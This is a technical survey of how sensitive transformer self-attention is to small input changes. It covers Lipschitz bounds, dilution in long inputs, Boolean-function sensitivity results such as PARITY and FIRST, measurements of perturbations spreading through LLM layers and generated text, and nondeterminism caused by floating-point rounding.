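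The upper and lower bounds match only in their rate of growth, though. The upper bound contains the factor ‖*A*‖*R*², which is at least γ*R*² and is absent from the lower bound. For these models, the bounds differ by a factor of hundreds or more. Long sequences can also be quite insensitive. For example, if all the tokens are identical and *V* leaves vectors unchanged, the local constant is exactly 1 at any length.

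For extremely long sequences, a different bound takes over. It treats the input as a distribution of tokens, in which only their proportions matter, and has no length term:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\lVert V\rVert\,(1+3\lVert A\rVert R^2)\,e^{2\lVert A\rVert R^2}.$$

The square-root bound grows without limit as *n* increases, so the exponential bound is eventually lower. But when ‖*A*‖*R*² is 100, the exponential bound exceeds 10<sup>89</sup>. Castin and colleagues found inputs whose sensitivity does grow exponentially in *R*², so the exponential isn't just a loose estimate. These inputs have one token on one side and an astronomical number of identical tokens on the other. No real text comes close to such inputs, so the square-root bound is the relevant one in practice.

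They also examined what happens when *n* stays fixed and the token vectors grow longer. For almost every arrangement of tokens, each row eventually puts all its weight on one token, the weight path disappears, and the bound settles at ‖*V*‖√*n*, however large *R* becomes. The exceptions are arrangements with exact ties between the highest scores, such as the token at zero in the non-Lipschitz proof. A randomly chosen arrangement has zero probability of containing such a tie. This limit is a simplified picture, because an arrangement of any finite size may still be close to a tie, and attention in trained models usually covers several tokens.

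### Measurements on text and on constructed inputs

To compare real text with the worst case, Castin and colleagues cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, with ten sequences for each even length. They ran these through the models, recorded the vectors entering an attention layer, and computed the layer's local Lipschitz constant for each sequence. The Jacobian for 100 tokens of 768 entries each has almost six billion entries, so they found the most it can stretch a vector without writing it out, by repeatedly applying the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector.

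The constant grew roughly as *n*<sup>1/4</sup> in pretrained BERT, with or without a causal mask, and in a randomly initialised GPT-2. At that rate, going from 2 to 100 tokens multiplies the constant by about 2.7, compared with 7.1 at the square-root rate.

In pretrained GPT-2, however, sensitivity could grow faster than √*n*, apparently because the learned position vectors increased the norms of the token vectors entering attention in longer sequences. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed *R*, but it means the quarter-power rate isn't a general law for trained language models. The test stopped at 100 tokens. Extrapolated to 100,000 tokens, sensitivity would grow by a further factor of 5.6 at the quarter-power rate or 32 at the √*n* rate, and the experiment can't establish which is closer.

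The constructed inputs did reach the square-root rate. Each consists of one token along a chosen direction and *n* − 1 identical tokens, either opposite it or halfway along the same direction. The radius was 15.5 for one BERT model and 21.5 for the other, close to the average for real tokens. For the random GPT-2, the radius had to be 100, compared with 27.7 for real tokens, because smaller values gave slower growth.

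These inputs are collections of vectors, and nobody has shown that any text produces them. Some might be impossible in other architectures. For instance, RMS normalisation cannot output two token vectors that point in the same direction if one is half as long as the other. The experiment shows that the layer's arithmetic allows growth at the square-root rate, but not whether a user or an attacker could cause that growth by entering text.

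### Bounds that depend on the attention map

A bound based only on *R* and the matrices has to cover every possible attention distribution. Yudin and colleagues use the actual one. Let *P* be the table of attention weights for an input *X*, and let *M<sub>i</sub>* be the softmax Jacobian for row *i*. Then the layer's Jacobian has a spectral norm of at most

$$\lVert V\rVert\left(\lVert P\rVert+2\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert A\rVert\max_i\lVert M_i\rVert\right).$$

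The first term covers the value path. The norm of *P* is 1 when attention is uniform and √*n* when every token gives all its attention to the same one. The second term covers the weight path, and one highly sensitive row is enough to make it large for the whole head.

In theory, this bound can be looser than the square-root one, because ‖*X*‖² can grow in proportion to sequence length. But when Yudin and colleagues computed it for 5,000 ImageNet photographs in a large vision transformer with 196 patches, it was tighter than all the earlier bounds they tested in every head and layer. It bounds the sensitivity only at the input where *P* was computed, so it has to be recomputed for each image.

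Emadi removes the length term by measuring something else. Instead of combining all the tokens, he takes the size of a change to be the size of the change in the worst-affected token. Attention outputs are averages, and an average of value changes is never longer than the longest of them, so the value path cannot accumulate with length. For ordinary attention, his bound is

$$\lVert W^O\rVert\sum_h\lVert V_h\rVert\left(1+\theta_h\,\frac{2r^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\lVert Q_h\rVert\,\lVert K_h\rVert\right),$$

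where *h* runs over the heads, *W<sup>O</sup>* is the matrix that mixes their outputs, *r* is the length of the longest token, and θ is his softmax factor for the most sensitive row. Sequence length doesn't appear, but width does. With tokens of length √768 and keys of 64 entries, the fraction alone is 192.

His result and the square-root bound are compatible because they measure change differently. Suppose one token changes by a length of 1 and all 10,000 outputs move by 1. The worst-affected token has moved as far as the input did, while the combined Euclidean change is 100 times as large. Converting a bound from one measure to the other can weaken it by a factor of up to √*n*, as Emadi notes, and the two bounds for L2 attention differ by the same factor. The Euclidean measure suits questions about total disturbance, but the worst-token measure may be more relevant if only one token's final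 state determines the answer, as in an image classifier with a class token.

The tokens 0, 10 and −10, with all matrices equal to 1, are simple enough to compare the bounds with the true value.

| Sensitivity at (0, 10, −10) | Euclidean length | Worst-affected token |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Bound using the attention map | 134 | – |
| Worst-token bound | – | 179 |
| Square-root bound, as stated | 625 | – |
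| Earlier bound proportional to *n*(*n* + 1) | 4,800 | – |

The attention-map bound is about twice the true value because it allows for equal effects from changed queries and changed keys, but for a token at zero, only the changed query has an effect. The square-root bound is higher partly because it must hold for every set of three tokens between −10 and 10.

The last row is a bound by Hu and colleagues. Luo (2025) lists it with the square-root bound in a survey of attention bounds in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, where the attention-map bound is the most recent entry. Luo attributes the absence of a global constant partly to growth with sequence length, but two tokens are enough to rule out such a constant if one is at zero and the other is far enough away.

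Later work has not replaced these results for standard attention. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) derives a finite constant for bounded inputs of fixed length but refers to Castin and colleagues for sharper figures. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a bound in the combined Euclidean measure that does not depend on length, but it applies to a layer redesigned to use Sinkhorn normalisation, which balances the attention each token receives as well as the attention it gives. This bound also contains an exponential factor, so it can still be large.

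### From a bound to a likely error

If a network can enlarge a change at most *L* times, a perturbation of length δ moves the output by at most *L*δ, and any answer with a safety margin larger than *L*δ cannot flip. This guarantee is useful only when *L* is low. A high bound doesn't establish that a harmful change exists, since the true maximum may be far lower.

Even an exact local Lipschitz constant describes only the most damaging direction. An input of 100 tokens with 768 entries each can move in 76,800 independent directions. If a layer stretches one of them 67 times and leaves the lengths of the others unchanged, its local Lipschitz constant is 67, but a random perturbation typically grows by only about 3 per cent. The worst direction may also require small coordinated changes to every token, whereas a typo or an altered image patch initially changes one or a few.

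The bound becomes looser when layers are combined, because multiplying the layers' bounds also multiplies their errors. If the bound for each of 12 layers were twice the true value, as in the three-token example, the product would be 4,096 times too high, even if each layer's output change pointed in the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

Residual connections add another source of error to the bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the sum of two functions' Lipschitz constants is an upper limit on the constant of their sum, but this limit ignores any cancellation between the functions. Emadi gives a simple case in which layers alternately add and subtract the same fraction of their input. With a fraction of one half, the limit allows each layer to multiply a change by 1.5, or by 130 over 12 layers. The layers actually multiply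 it by 1.5 and 0.5 in turn, so 18 per cent of the original change remains after 12 layers.

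## Does linking every token to every other amplify a local change?

The argument for amplification is that self-attention spreads a local change across the whole sequence, and every further layer makes the disturbance worse. Without a causal mask, every token can attend to a changed token, so one self-attention layer can alter every token's hidden state. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these altered states, and so on through the network. A convolution spreads a change far more slowly. If each output depends on one position and its two neighbors, a changed token alters three positions after one layer and five after two, and the change needs 99 layers to cross a sequence of 100 tokens.

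The premises about reach are correct, but the conclusion is about size.

### Spreading a change and enlarging it

Suppose that the value of one token changes by a vector of length *d*, that the attention weights stay fixed, and that each of the *n* tokens gives the changed token a weight of *w*. Every output then changes by *wd*. Taken together as one long vector, the outputs change by a Euclidean length of

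$$d\,w\sqrt{n}.$$

With 100 tokens and uniform attention, *w* is 0.01, so the change reaches every token but its total size falls to 0.1*d*. A convolution that averages three neighbouring positions produces three changes of *d*/3, for a total of 0.58*d*, so attention's wider average leaves less of the change.

If all 100 tokens attend only to the changed one, each receives the whole change and the total is 10*d*. The total exceeds *d* whenever *w* is above 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 tokens. Global links therefore spread a change, but they amplify it only when attention is concentrated enough on the changed token. The amplification then grows with √*n*, the same rate as in Castin and colleagues' worst-case bound. Even then, no single token, such as an image classifier's class token, changes by more than *d*.

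Concentrated attention also makes the layer less sensitive to changes in the other tokens. When all the tokens attend only to one, changing the value of any of the other 99 has no effect. In general, the squares of the weights each token assigns add up to at most one. If the changed token is chosen at random, the average squared total is therefore at most *d*², and the change can grow a lot only if it is made to one of the few tokens that many others attend to.

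Later layers can build on a change, as the argument supposes. Suppose that attention is uniform, the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and a residual connection adds the result to each token. After one layer, each of the other 99 tokens has changed by 0.01*d*. These changes all point the same way, so they accumulate to 0.03*d* after two layers, 0.63*d* after six and 41*d* after twelve. But each layer also doubles the average hidden state, with or without a perturbation, so the average change stays the same fraction of the average state. Rescaling the states to a standard size would therefore remove most of the growth.

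### Dilution in long inputs

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) gives evidence against the idea that linking every token to every other amplifies a local change. It proves that in transformers with a fixed number of layers, bounded attention scores and no layer normalisation, changing one input token moves the final hidden state at any other position by at most a constant divided by the input length *n*, or O(1/*n*).

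The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If every score lies between −*A* and *A*, no attention weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}}\le\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

Each other token therefore receives at most this share of the perturbed token's change. In the next layer it receives such a share again, plus an average of the changes in all the other tokens. Those changes are already of order 1/*n*, so their average is too. The feed-forward block can multiply the result by a constant, but only a fixed number of times, because the number of layers is fixed.

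The inequality in Hahn's proof covers only the change that passes through the values, but the change that passes through the attention weights is also of order 1/*n*. If a token's weight is of order 1/*n*, a bounded change in its score can shift only about that much attention. The other tokens' queries and keys change only by order 1/*n*, so they hardly affect the scores. Hahn points out that a similar proof works for convolutions followed by average pooling, which takes the mean over all positions. The dilution comes from averaging many inputs in a fixed number of steps, so it isn't specific to attention.

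The constant can be enormous. If *A* is 1, the limit on a weight among 100 tokens is 7.5 per cent. If *A* is 5, the limit is above 100 per cent, and so useless, until the input has about 22,000 tokens. Castin and colleagues' figures for BERT and GPT-2 imply that *A*, the limit on the scores, is at least 100, in which case the input would need some 10<sup>87</sup> tokens before the limit on a weight became useful. The constant also grows with depth. In the twelve-layer example, the other tokens change by 4,095*d*/*n*, which is 41*d* for 100 tokens and 0.004*d* for a million. The theorem shows that dilution eventually outweighs amplification as the input grows, but it guarantees little at the lengths people use.

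### Right answers with little confidence

A diluted change can still flip an answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the parameters of a transformer by hand for a task called FIRST, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. A class token attends to the first symbol with a score of *c* and to everything else with a score of zero, and the other tokens' values contribute nothing. The output is

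$$s=\pm\frac12\cdot\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n-1},$$

with a plus sign if the first symbol is 1. A standard function then turns *s* into a probability, which is above one half whenever *s* is positive.

| Tokens, with *c* = 5 | Weight on the first symbol | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.574 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.516 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.502 |

The network answers correctly at every length, and changing the first symbol always flips its answer. In long strings, however, the output barely moves, because dilution reduces both the size of the change and the network's confidence.

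In a trained network, the values of the other tokens are unlikely to be exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak analysed a version in which these values also affect the output. There, the first symbol reliably decides the answer only if *c* is greater than ln(*n* − 1), the score at which one token gets half the weight. With *c* = 5, this holds for up to 149 tokens. In longer strings, the other symbols can outweigh the first.

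Trained transformers showed the same kind of failure. None of those trained on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000, and those trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention went to the first symbol of the test strings. These networks gave wrong answers because the one symbol that mattered had too little influence, which is the opposite of what the amplification argument predicts.

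### Two ways around dilution

As a remedy, Chiang and Cholak propose multiplying all attention scores by ln *n*. A score of 1 becomes ln *n*, whose exponential is *n*, so the first symbol's weight is *n*/(2*n* − 1), just over half at any length. Hahn's theorem no longer applies, because the scores are not bounded as the input grows. With this change, transformers trained on FIRST at any of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000. A small English–Vietnamese translation model trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens also did better on longer ones. Its BLEU score on them, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. The scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

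Layer normalisation can also counter this dilution, because it can enlarge differences that attention has made very small. Suppose a token's vector has 16 entries, of which one is *s*, another is −*s*, and the rest are zero. Its standard deviation is proportional to the size of *s*, so dividing by it turns the first entry into 2.83 if *s* is positive or −2.83 if *s* is negative, however small *s* is.

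In practice, the small constant ε in the denominator limits this enlargement. With ε at 0.00001, an *s* of 0.1 still becomes 2.82, but 0.001 becomes 0.31 and 0.00001 becomes 0.003. In long enough inputs, dilution therefore makes the change small again. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the O(1/*n*) limit holds for normalised transformers whenever ε is above zero and the parameters are bounded. Once the strings are long enough, such a transformer cannot keep a fixed margin between its "yes" and "no" outputs on any task where changing one symbol can change the answer, including FIRST.

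The constants here are also very loose. The proof allows normalisation to enlarge a difference by up to 1 + 1/√ε in each layer, which comes to about 10<sup>30</sup> over twelve layers with the usual ε. At lengths where dilution is already noticeable but the theorem does not yet apply, normalisation can restore a small difference that attention has produced. This amplification comes from a step that handles each token separately, so it does not depend on global links.

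### Counting the symbols that matter

Theorists often study a network's final answer on strings of 0s and 1s because they can count exactly how many changes to the input alter that answer. The sensitivity of a function at one string is the number of positions where flipping the symbol changes the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length, and maximum sensitivity is its highest value.

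Besides FIRST, papers often use PARITY (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), MAJORITY (whether there are more 1s than 0s) and OR (whether there is any 1). The counts below are for strings of 101 symbols.

| Function | Strings where some flip changes the answer | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | all | 101 | 101 |
| MAJORITY | 16% | 8.0 | 51 |
| FIRST | all | 1 | 1 |
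| OR | 102 of 2<sup>101</sup> | about 10<sup>−28</sup> | 101 |

Whatever settings they tried, Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to compute PARITY, which has the highest possible average sensitivity. PARITY should have suited transformers well if global links made them prone to amplify local changes. Chiang and Cholak did build a transformer by hand that gave perfect answers on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. For an even number *n* of tokens, its output is at most 2/*n*² away from zero, or two millionths for 1,000 tokens.

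### Why highly sensitive transformers are brittle

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difference between what transformers can express and what they can learn. They prove that a transformer with *H* heads per layer satisfies

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[B^2]\;\ge\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\ln n}}-\frac{H}{n}.$$

*C* grows with the size of the learned matrices. *B* measures how strongly the normalisation steps can enlarge differences, multiplied over all the layers, and 𝔼 is the average over input strings. For PARITY, the first term on the right is 4.7 for strings of 100 symbols and 33 for 10,000, so either the matrices or the enlargement must grow with length. For MAJORITY, the same term is below 0.4 and falls slowly with length, so neither has to grow.

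Relying on normalisation makes the solution fragile. Normalisation enlarges differences strongly only when a token's entries are almost equal, and a small random change to the learned parameters tends to pull the entries apart. The enlargement then collapses, and the network loses most of its sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long enough strings, even a minute random change to the parameters of a sufficiently wide PARITY transformer produces a mean squared error of about 1, the same as if every output of 1 or −1 had become 0. High sensitivity to the input thus requires high sensitivity to the parameters, so gradual training is unlikely to find such a solution or stay on it.

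To test this, they trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, ten times for each function and length. Random changes to the parameters did more damage to PARITY models as the strings got longer. The damage to MAJORITY and FIRST models was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly depended on length. PARITY models did converge at these short lengths. At length 25, the drop in error coincided with a sharp rise in sensitivity to parameter changes.

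Their theorems apply to a single pass through an encoder with one output. They describe very long strings, so they do not give the length at which learning breaks down. A transformer can handle PARITY well if it writes out the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on, because each step depends only on the previous result and one new symbol. Hahn and Rofin found little brittleness in such models even for strings of around 300 symbols. Flipping a symbol changes every later intermediate result, but this sensitivity comes from the chain of written steps, so no single pass has to produce it.

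### What a second layer adds

No one-layer transformer can compute PARITY for every input length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that, on inputs of length *n*, such a transformer has average sensitivity of at most about √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors, while PARITY has average sensitivity *n*. Unlike Hahn's theorem, theirs does not require bounded attention scores, but it assumes a layer without normalisation.

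The proof relies on the simple form that attention takes in the first layer. Each symbol has only two possible values, so it adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator of the weighted average and one of two fixed amounts to the denominator. Every entry of a head's output is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the string, no matter how sharp the softmax is. The answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degree does not grow with the string's length, and an earlier theorem by Kane limits how often flipping one symbol can change such a sign. The limit is nearly exact, because uniform attention in one layer can compute MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity grows as √*n*.

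Two layers are enough for PARITY, though the known two-layer constructions need unusual features, such as normalisation with ε set to zero. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer version that uses ordinary softmax attention without normalisation and works with or without a causal mask. Their definition only requires the right answer to be the most probable, by any margin, so the construction is compatible with the theorems about shrinking outputs.

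An observation by Hahn and Rofin suggests why depth matters so much. A string has an odd number of 1s exactly when, for most of its 1s, more than half of all the 1s are at or before that position. With three 1s, this is true of the second and third, which is a majority. With four, it is true of the third and fourth, which is only half. PARITY is therefore a majority vote over the results of other majority votes. Each vote has an average sensitivity of about √*n*, and nesting them raises it to *n*. Stacked layers can thus compound sensitivity, which the amplification argument depends on, but only if their parameters combine the votes in just the right way.

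### Networks with random parameters

Randomly chosen parameters rarely make a transformer highly sensitive. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) sampled untrained transformers, mostly on strings of 20 symbols. If every possible function were equally likely, flipping one symbol would change the answer about half the time. The transformers were heavily skewed towards much lower sensitivity, more so than recurrent networks.

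Kövér and colleagues prove a version of this for long strings. They set ε to zero, which allows normalisation to enlarge differences without limit, and choose the parameters at random. With probability one, once the strings are long enough, there are at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings where no single flip changes the answer, where *D* is the length of the hidden states and *L* the number of layers. For hidden states with 768 entries and 12 layers, the exponent is about 27. A function drawn at random from all possible ones has only one such string on average, whatever the length, and about 37 per cent of the time it has none.

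PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so a randomly initialised transformer almost surely fails to compute either with a fixed margin on long inputs. MAJORITY has exponentially many, so the theorem does not apply to it. Yet in the same paper, trained transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem concerns initial parameters rather than training, and like the others, it may apply only to inputs far longer than those tested. Measurements of networks at ordinary lengths offer more practical support. Sensitivities clustered near zero before training, and the bias towards low sensitivity persisted afterwards.

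### Low on average, extreme at one input

A single change can still have a huge effect on some inputs. Hahn and Rofin give an example based on OR, in which each token attends to every 1 with a score of ln *n* and to every 0 with a score of −ln *n*, where *n* is the length of the string. In a string of 100 zeros, each symbol receives 1 per cent of every token's attention. If one of them becomes a 1, its score rises from −4.6 to 4.6, and it receives 99 per cent of every token's attention. This is the concentrated case from the spreading arithmetic, except that here the change itself causes the concentration.

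If half the symbols are 1s, each 1 has about 2 per cent of the weight, and adding another makes little difference. Nearly all random strings of 100 symbols are close to this balance, so the average sensitivity of OR is practically zero, although its maximum is as high as that of PARITY. The average over random strings is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can look for an input as sensitive as the string of zeros.

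Hahn and Rofin formalize this contrast in a theorem about the first layer. They flip each symbol of a string in turn and add up the resulting changes in one token's attention weights. For all but a fraction *H*/*n*² of strings, the sum is at most 136 ln *n* + 10. One flip can change the weights by at most 2 in total, so the sum can never exceed 2*n* anyway. The theorem doesn't improve on that limit for 100 symbols, but it lowers the limit from 2,000 to about 950 for 1,000 symbols and from 200,000 to about 1,600 for 100,000. Typical inputs are much less sensitive than the worst ones, but the proof shows this clearly only for long strings.

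Random strings are also a poor model of text, because words in text depend on one another and some matter far more than others. We therefore can't use a theorem about the average string to determine how much a trained language model responds to a changed word.

### Trained models respond most to nearby tokens

Measurements on real sentences suggest that trained transformers make limited use of links between distant tokens. In *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020) computed how strongly each token's attention output in BERT depends on each token entering the layer, using 100 sentences from each of four language tasks. Each token's output depended most on tokens within two positions of it, less on more distant tokens grammatically linked to it, and negligibly on the rest.

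The comparison somewhat overstates the role of neighbours, because the group within two positions includes the token itself, whose query also affects the result. It also considers each layer separately, but a change that moves two positions per layer can travel 24 positions through BERT's twelve layers. Even so, the small influence of distant tokens is evidence against the idea that a typical local change strongly disturbs the whole sequence at once.

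Pande and colleagues then trained models whose encoder heads could draw values only from nearby tokens. Translation quality barely changed, falling 0.14 BLEU points from English to Russian and rising 0.11 from English to German. On the four language tasks, the restricted models lost 2 to 3 per cent. In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) report that a language model predicts only slightly worse when it uses the last 8 or 16 tokens instead of 512.

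These results come from older models and fairly short texts, and don't carry over to a prompt of many thousands of tokens in which the answer depends on one distant sentence. The restricted heads also kept some global links, because Pande and colleagues computed the softmax over the whole sentence before setting the distant weights to zero. A changed word far away could therefore still alter how much weight the nearby tokens received.

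## Measurements of tiny changes passing through layers and generated text

Pande and colleagues examined BERT's layers one at a time, but a tiny change must pass through all of a model's layers, and often through hundreds of generated tokens, before it can alter an answer. Jaca and colleagues tracked such changes through the whole process by adding random vectors to the prompt embeddings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 entries. It always picked the most probable next token, without random sampling. The researchers repeated the layer measurements on Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and found the same pattern.

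### How far each block can stretch a change

The spectral norm of the attention Jacobian, with the whole sequence treated as one long vector, was above 1 in every layer. It grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, so it roughly doubled when the text was four times as long. Castin and colleagues had proved that the norm grows at this rate in the worst case, but in BERT they measured growth closer to the fourth root.

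Jaca and colleagues attribute the stretching to the weight path. They argue that the value path can't enlarge a change beyond what the value and output matrices allow, because attention only averages the changed values. That is true of the worst-affected token, but their norm measures the combined change in all tokens. When many tokens attend to the changed one, the value path alone can make the combined change grow with the square root of the sequence length, so the measured norms don't show which path causes the stretching.

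They also measured attention entropy as a share of its maximum at each position. This ratio varied between 0.4 and 0.8. For a token that can attend to 100 others, 0.4 is the entropy of attention spread evenly over about 6 tokens, and 0.8 over about 40. Attention had therefore not collapsed onto single tokens, which would have stopped tiny changes from affecting the output through the attention weights. One token can still dominate at a ratio in this range. If one token has 60 per cent of the weight and 99 others share the rest equally, the ratio is 0.55.

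The feed-forward blocks could stretch changes too. Their spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, and the squared stretch averaged over random directions was above 1 in all but the first few. A feed-forward block handles each token separately, so this growth doesn't depend on interactions between tokens. For attention, Jaca and colleagues report only the stretch in the worst direction, which is weak evidence of how attention affects a random change.

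### Why normalisation shrinks a change and the residual connection keeps it

The model uses RMS normalisation, which divides a token's vector *x* by the typical size *S* of its entries. Leaving out the learned scale, a small change δ*x* becomes

$$\delta y=\frac1S\left(\delta x-\frac{x\cdot\delta x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right),\qquad S=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt D},$$

where *D* is the number of entries. The subtraction removes the part of the change that points along *x*, because that part only alters the vector's length, and normalisation gives every vector the same length anyway. The remainder shrinks by a factor of *S*. If earlier layers have made both the hidden state and the change ten times as long, normalisation cancels the tenfold growth before the next block receives the change.

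The subtraction that Jaca and colleagues emphasize has little effect on a random change, because with 1,536 entries only about 1/1,536 of the change's squared length lies along *x*. Nearly all the contraction comes from dividing by *S*, which shrinks the change only if *S* is above 1. When the entries of a hidden state are typically smaller than 1, the same division enlarges the change.

Only the attention or feed-forward block receives the normalised vector. The residual connection carries the whole change past the block. If *J* is the Jacobian of the block and its normalisation step together, the outgoing change is

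$$\delta x+J\,\delta x .$$

A change can therefore survive even if the block doesn't respond to it. Whether it grows depends on the direction of what the block adds. Suppose each of the 56 blocks in a 28-layer model adds a change 0.3 times as long as the incoming one. If the added change is always perpendicular to the incoming one, the total change grows about elevenfold. If it always points the same way, the total grows more than two million times. If it always points the opposite way, almost nothing remains. The norms of the separate blocks are the same in all three cases.

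### Growth, plateau and contraction

Jaca and colleagues placed slightly different starting vectors around one token's embedding and tracked the differences between them from layer to layer. The differences grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. They interpret the plateau as the stage where the model mixes in most of the context, and the late contraction as the model narrowing its prediction to a next token.

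The plateau means that the middle layers together barely enlarge a typical change, although the blocks inside them can enlarge some changes considerably. By comparison, if every layer doubled a change, 28 layers would multiply it by 268 million.

Within the plateau, the size of the change was proportional to the initial perturbation size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the perturbation almost exactly doubled its effect. For changes this small, the Jacobian approximates the change well, and the exponential in the softmax has no visible effect. For the very smallest perturbations, the measured change stopped shrinking because rounding also produced differences. In the 16-bit format used for these runs, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are spaced about 0.0005 apart.

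*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of model, a 12-layer BERT that classifies film reviews. In each of 500 reviews, Conti and colleagues replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and kept the five replacements that moved the embeddings least. The difference between the original and changed reviews grew with depth and then fell in the last layer. They attribute the fall to that layer's specialisation in classification, which can't apply to a text generator. Both studies report the absolute size of the change, so if hidden states also lengthen with depth, that accounts for part of the growth.

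### From a hidden difference to a different word

Jaca and colleagues then had the model generate text in pairs of runs that started from slightly different embeddings, and compared the last layer's hidden states token by token. In about 90 per cent of the pairs, both runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. When these runs later produced different tokens, the distance jumped and the texts quickly diverged.

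The pattern arises because each step adds only the chosen token to the text. If both runs choose the same token, the next step starts from exactly the same embedding in both. The perturbation then remains only in the keys and values stored for earlier tokens, and attention can carry it from there to later tokens. Once the runs choose different tokens, they are processing different texts, and the distance between them no longer measures how much the network has amplified the original change.

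Attention is the only route from the prompt to later tokens, so Jaca and colleagues tested its role by letting each token attend only to itself and a limited number of tokens before it. They used a perturbation of size 0.0001 and counted the tokens that two runs generated before they first differed.

| Attention window | When the two texts differed |
|---|---|
| One token (itself only) | Never |
| Very small | Almost at once |
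| Intermediate | Never |
| Large enough to keep the prompt in view | After a delay |

By their account, the perturbed prompt drops out of an intermediate window once identical generated tokens fill it. In a deep network, the prompt's influence can last longer than the window's length, because each layer can pass on what the previous one picked up. With 28 layers and a window of 16 tokens, traces of the prompt can travel 28 × 15 = 420 tokens. If two runs still agree after that, they remain identical.

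The experiment confirms that attention carries the change, which the architecture already implies, but it doesn't show that attention enlarges it. A wider window made the model less sensitive, up to a point. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the larger shared context suppresses the perturbation at first, which resembles the dilution in Hahn's theorem. Alternatively, a model trained with full context may work badly when it can attend to only a few tokens. Its leading candidates for the next token might then be nearly tied, and a tiny change could easily reverse their order.

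### Is this chaos?

Jaca and colleagues describe the model as chaotic, or close to it. In a chaotic system, the state stays within a bounded region, but the distance between two nearby states grows on average as

$$d(t)\approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t},\qquad \lambda>0 .$$

The hidden states are bounded and the texts diverge, which fits the description. But the distance grew in jumps, and exponential curves generally fitted it poorly. λ could be negative before the first different token. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate λ robustly because tokens are discrete, so they also count the tokens before the first difference.

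That number could help distinguish chaos from a simpler explanation. If hidden changes grow exponentially, making the initial change a tenth as large delays the split by a fixed number of tokens. If they stay about the same size and flip a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, a change a tenth as large needs a tie ten times as close, so the split should take roughly ten times as many tokens.

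The rest of Jaca and colleagues' evidence is geometric. Plots of when the hidden states return close to earlier ones resemble those of known chaotic systems. The states also seem to occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available, but the estimated dimension depends on the distance measure, and the researchers treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise value. Their main analysis of generated text covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much smaller than leading systems.

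Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, also use the word "chaos", but they identify three regimes. Below an input-dependent threshold, perturbations vanish and the output stays constant. Above it, rounding errors dominate and outputs diverge. For still larger perturbations, the real difference between the inputs outweighs the rounding errors. They trace the outcome to the early layers, where a small change either grows rapidly or disappears. In textbook chaos, even arbitrarily small changes can grow, although every computer simulation has a smallest possible step. "Chaos" is therefore a stronger word than the evidence justifies. The measurements do establish that a tiny change sometimes leads to a different text, usually after a period with no visible effect.

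### Rounding error as a natural experiment

Rounding in computer arithmetic also introduces tiny perturbations during ordinary use. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and that order can vary with the hardware and the number of requests a server processes together.

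Horace He demonstrates the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The larger group must have split again later, because the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

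The main cause was the changing load on the server. The server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. When Thinking Machines used software that keeps the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

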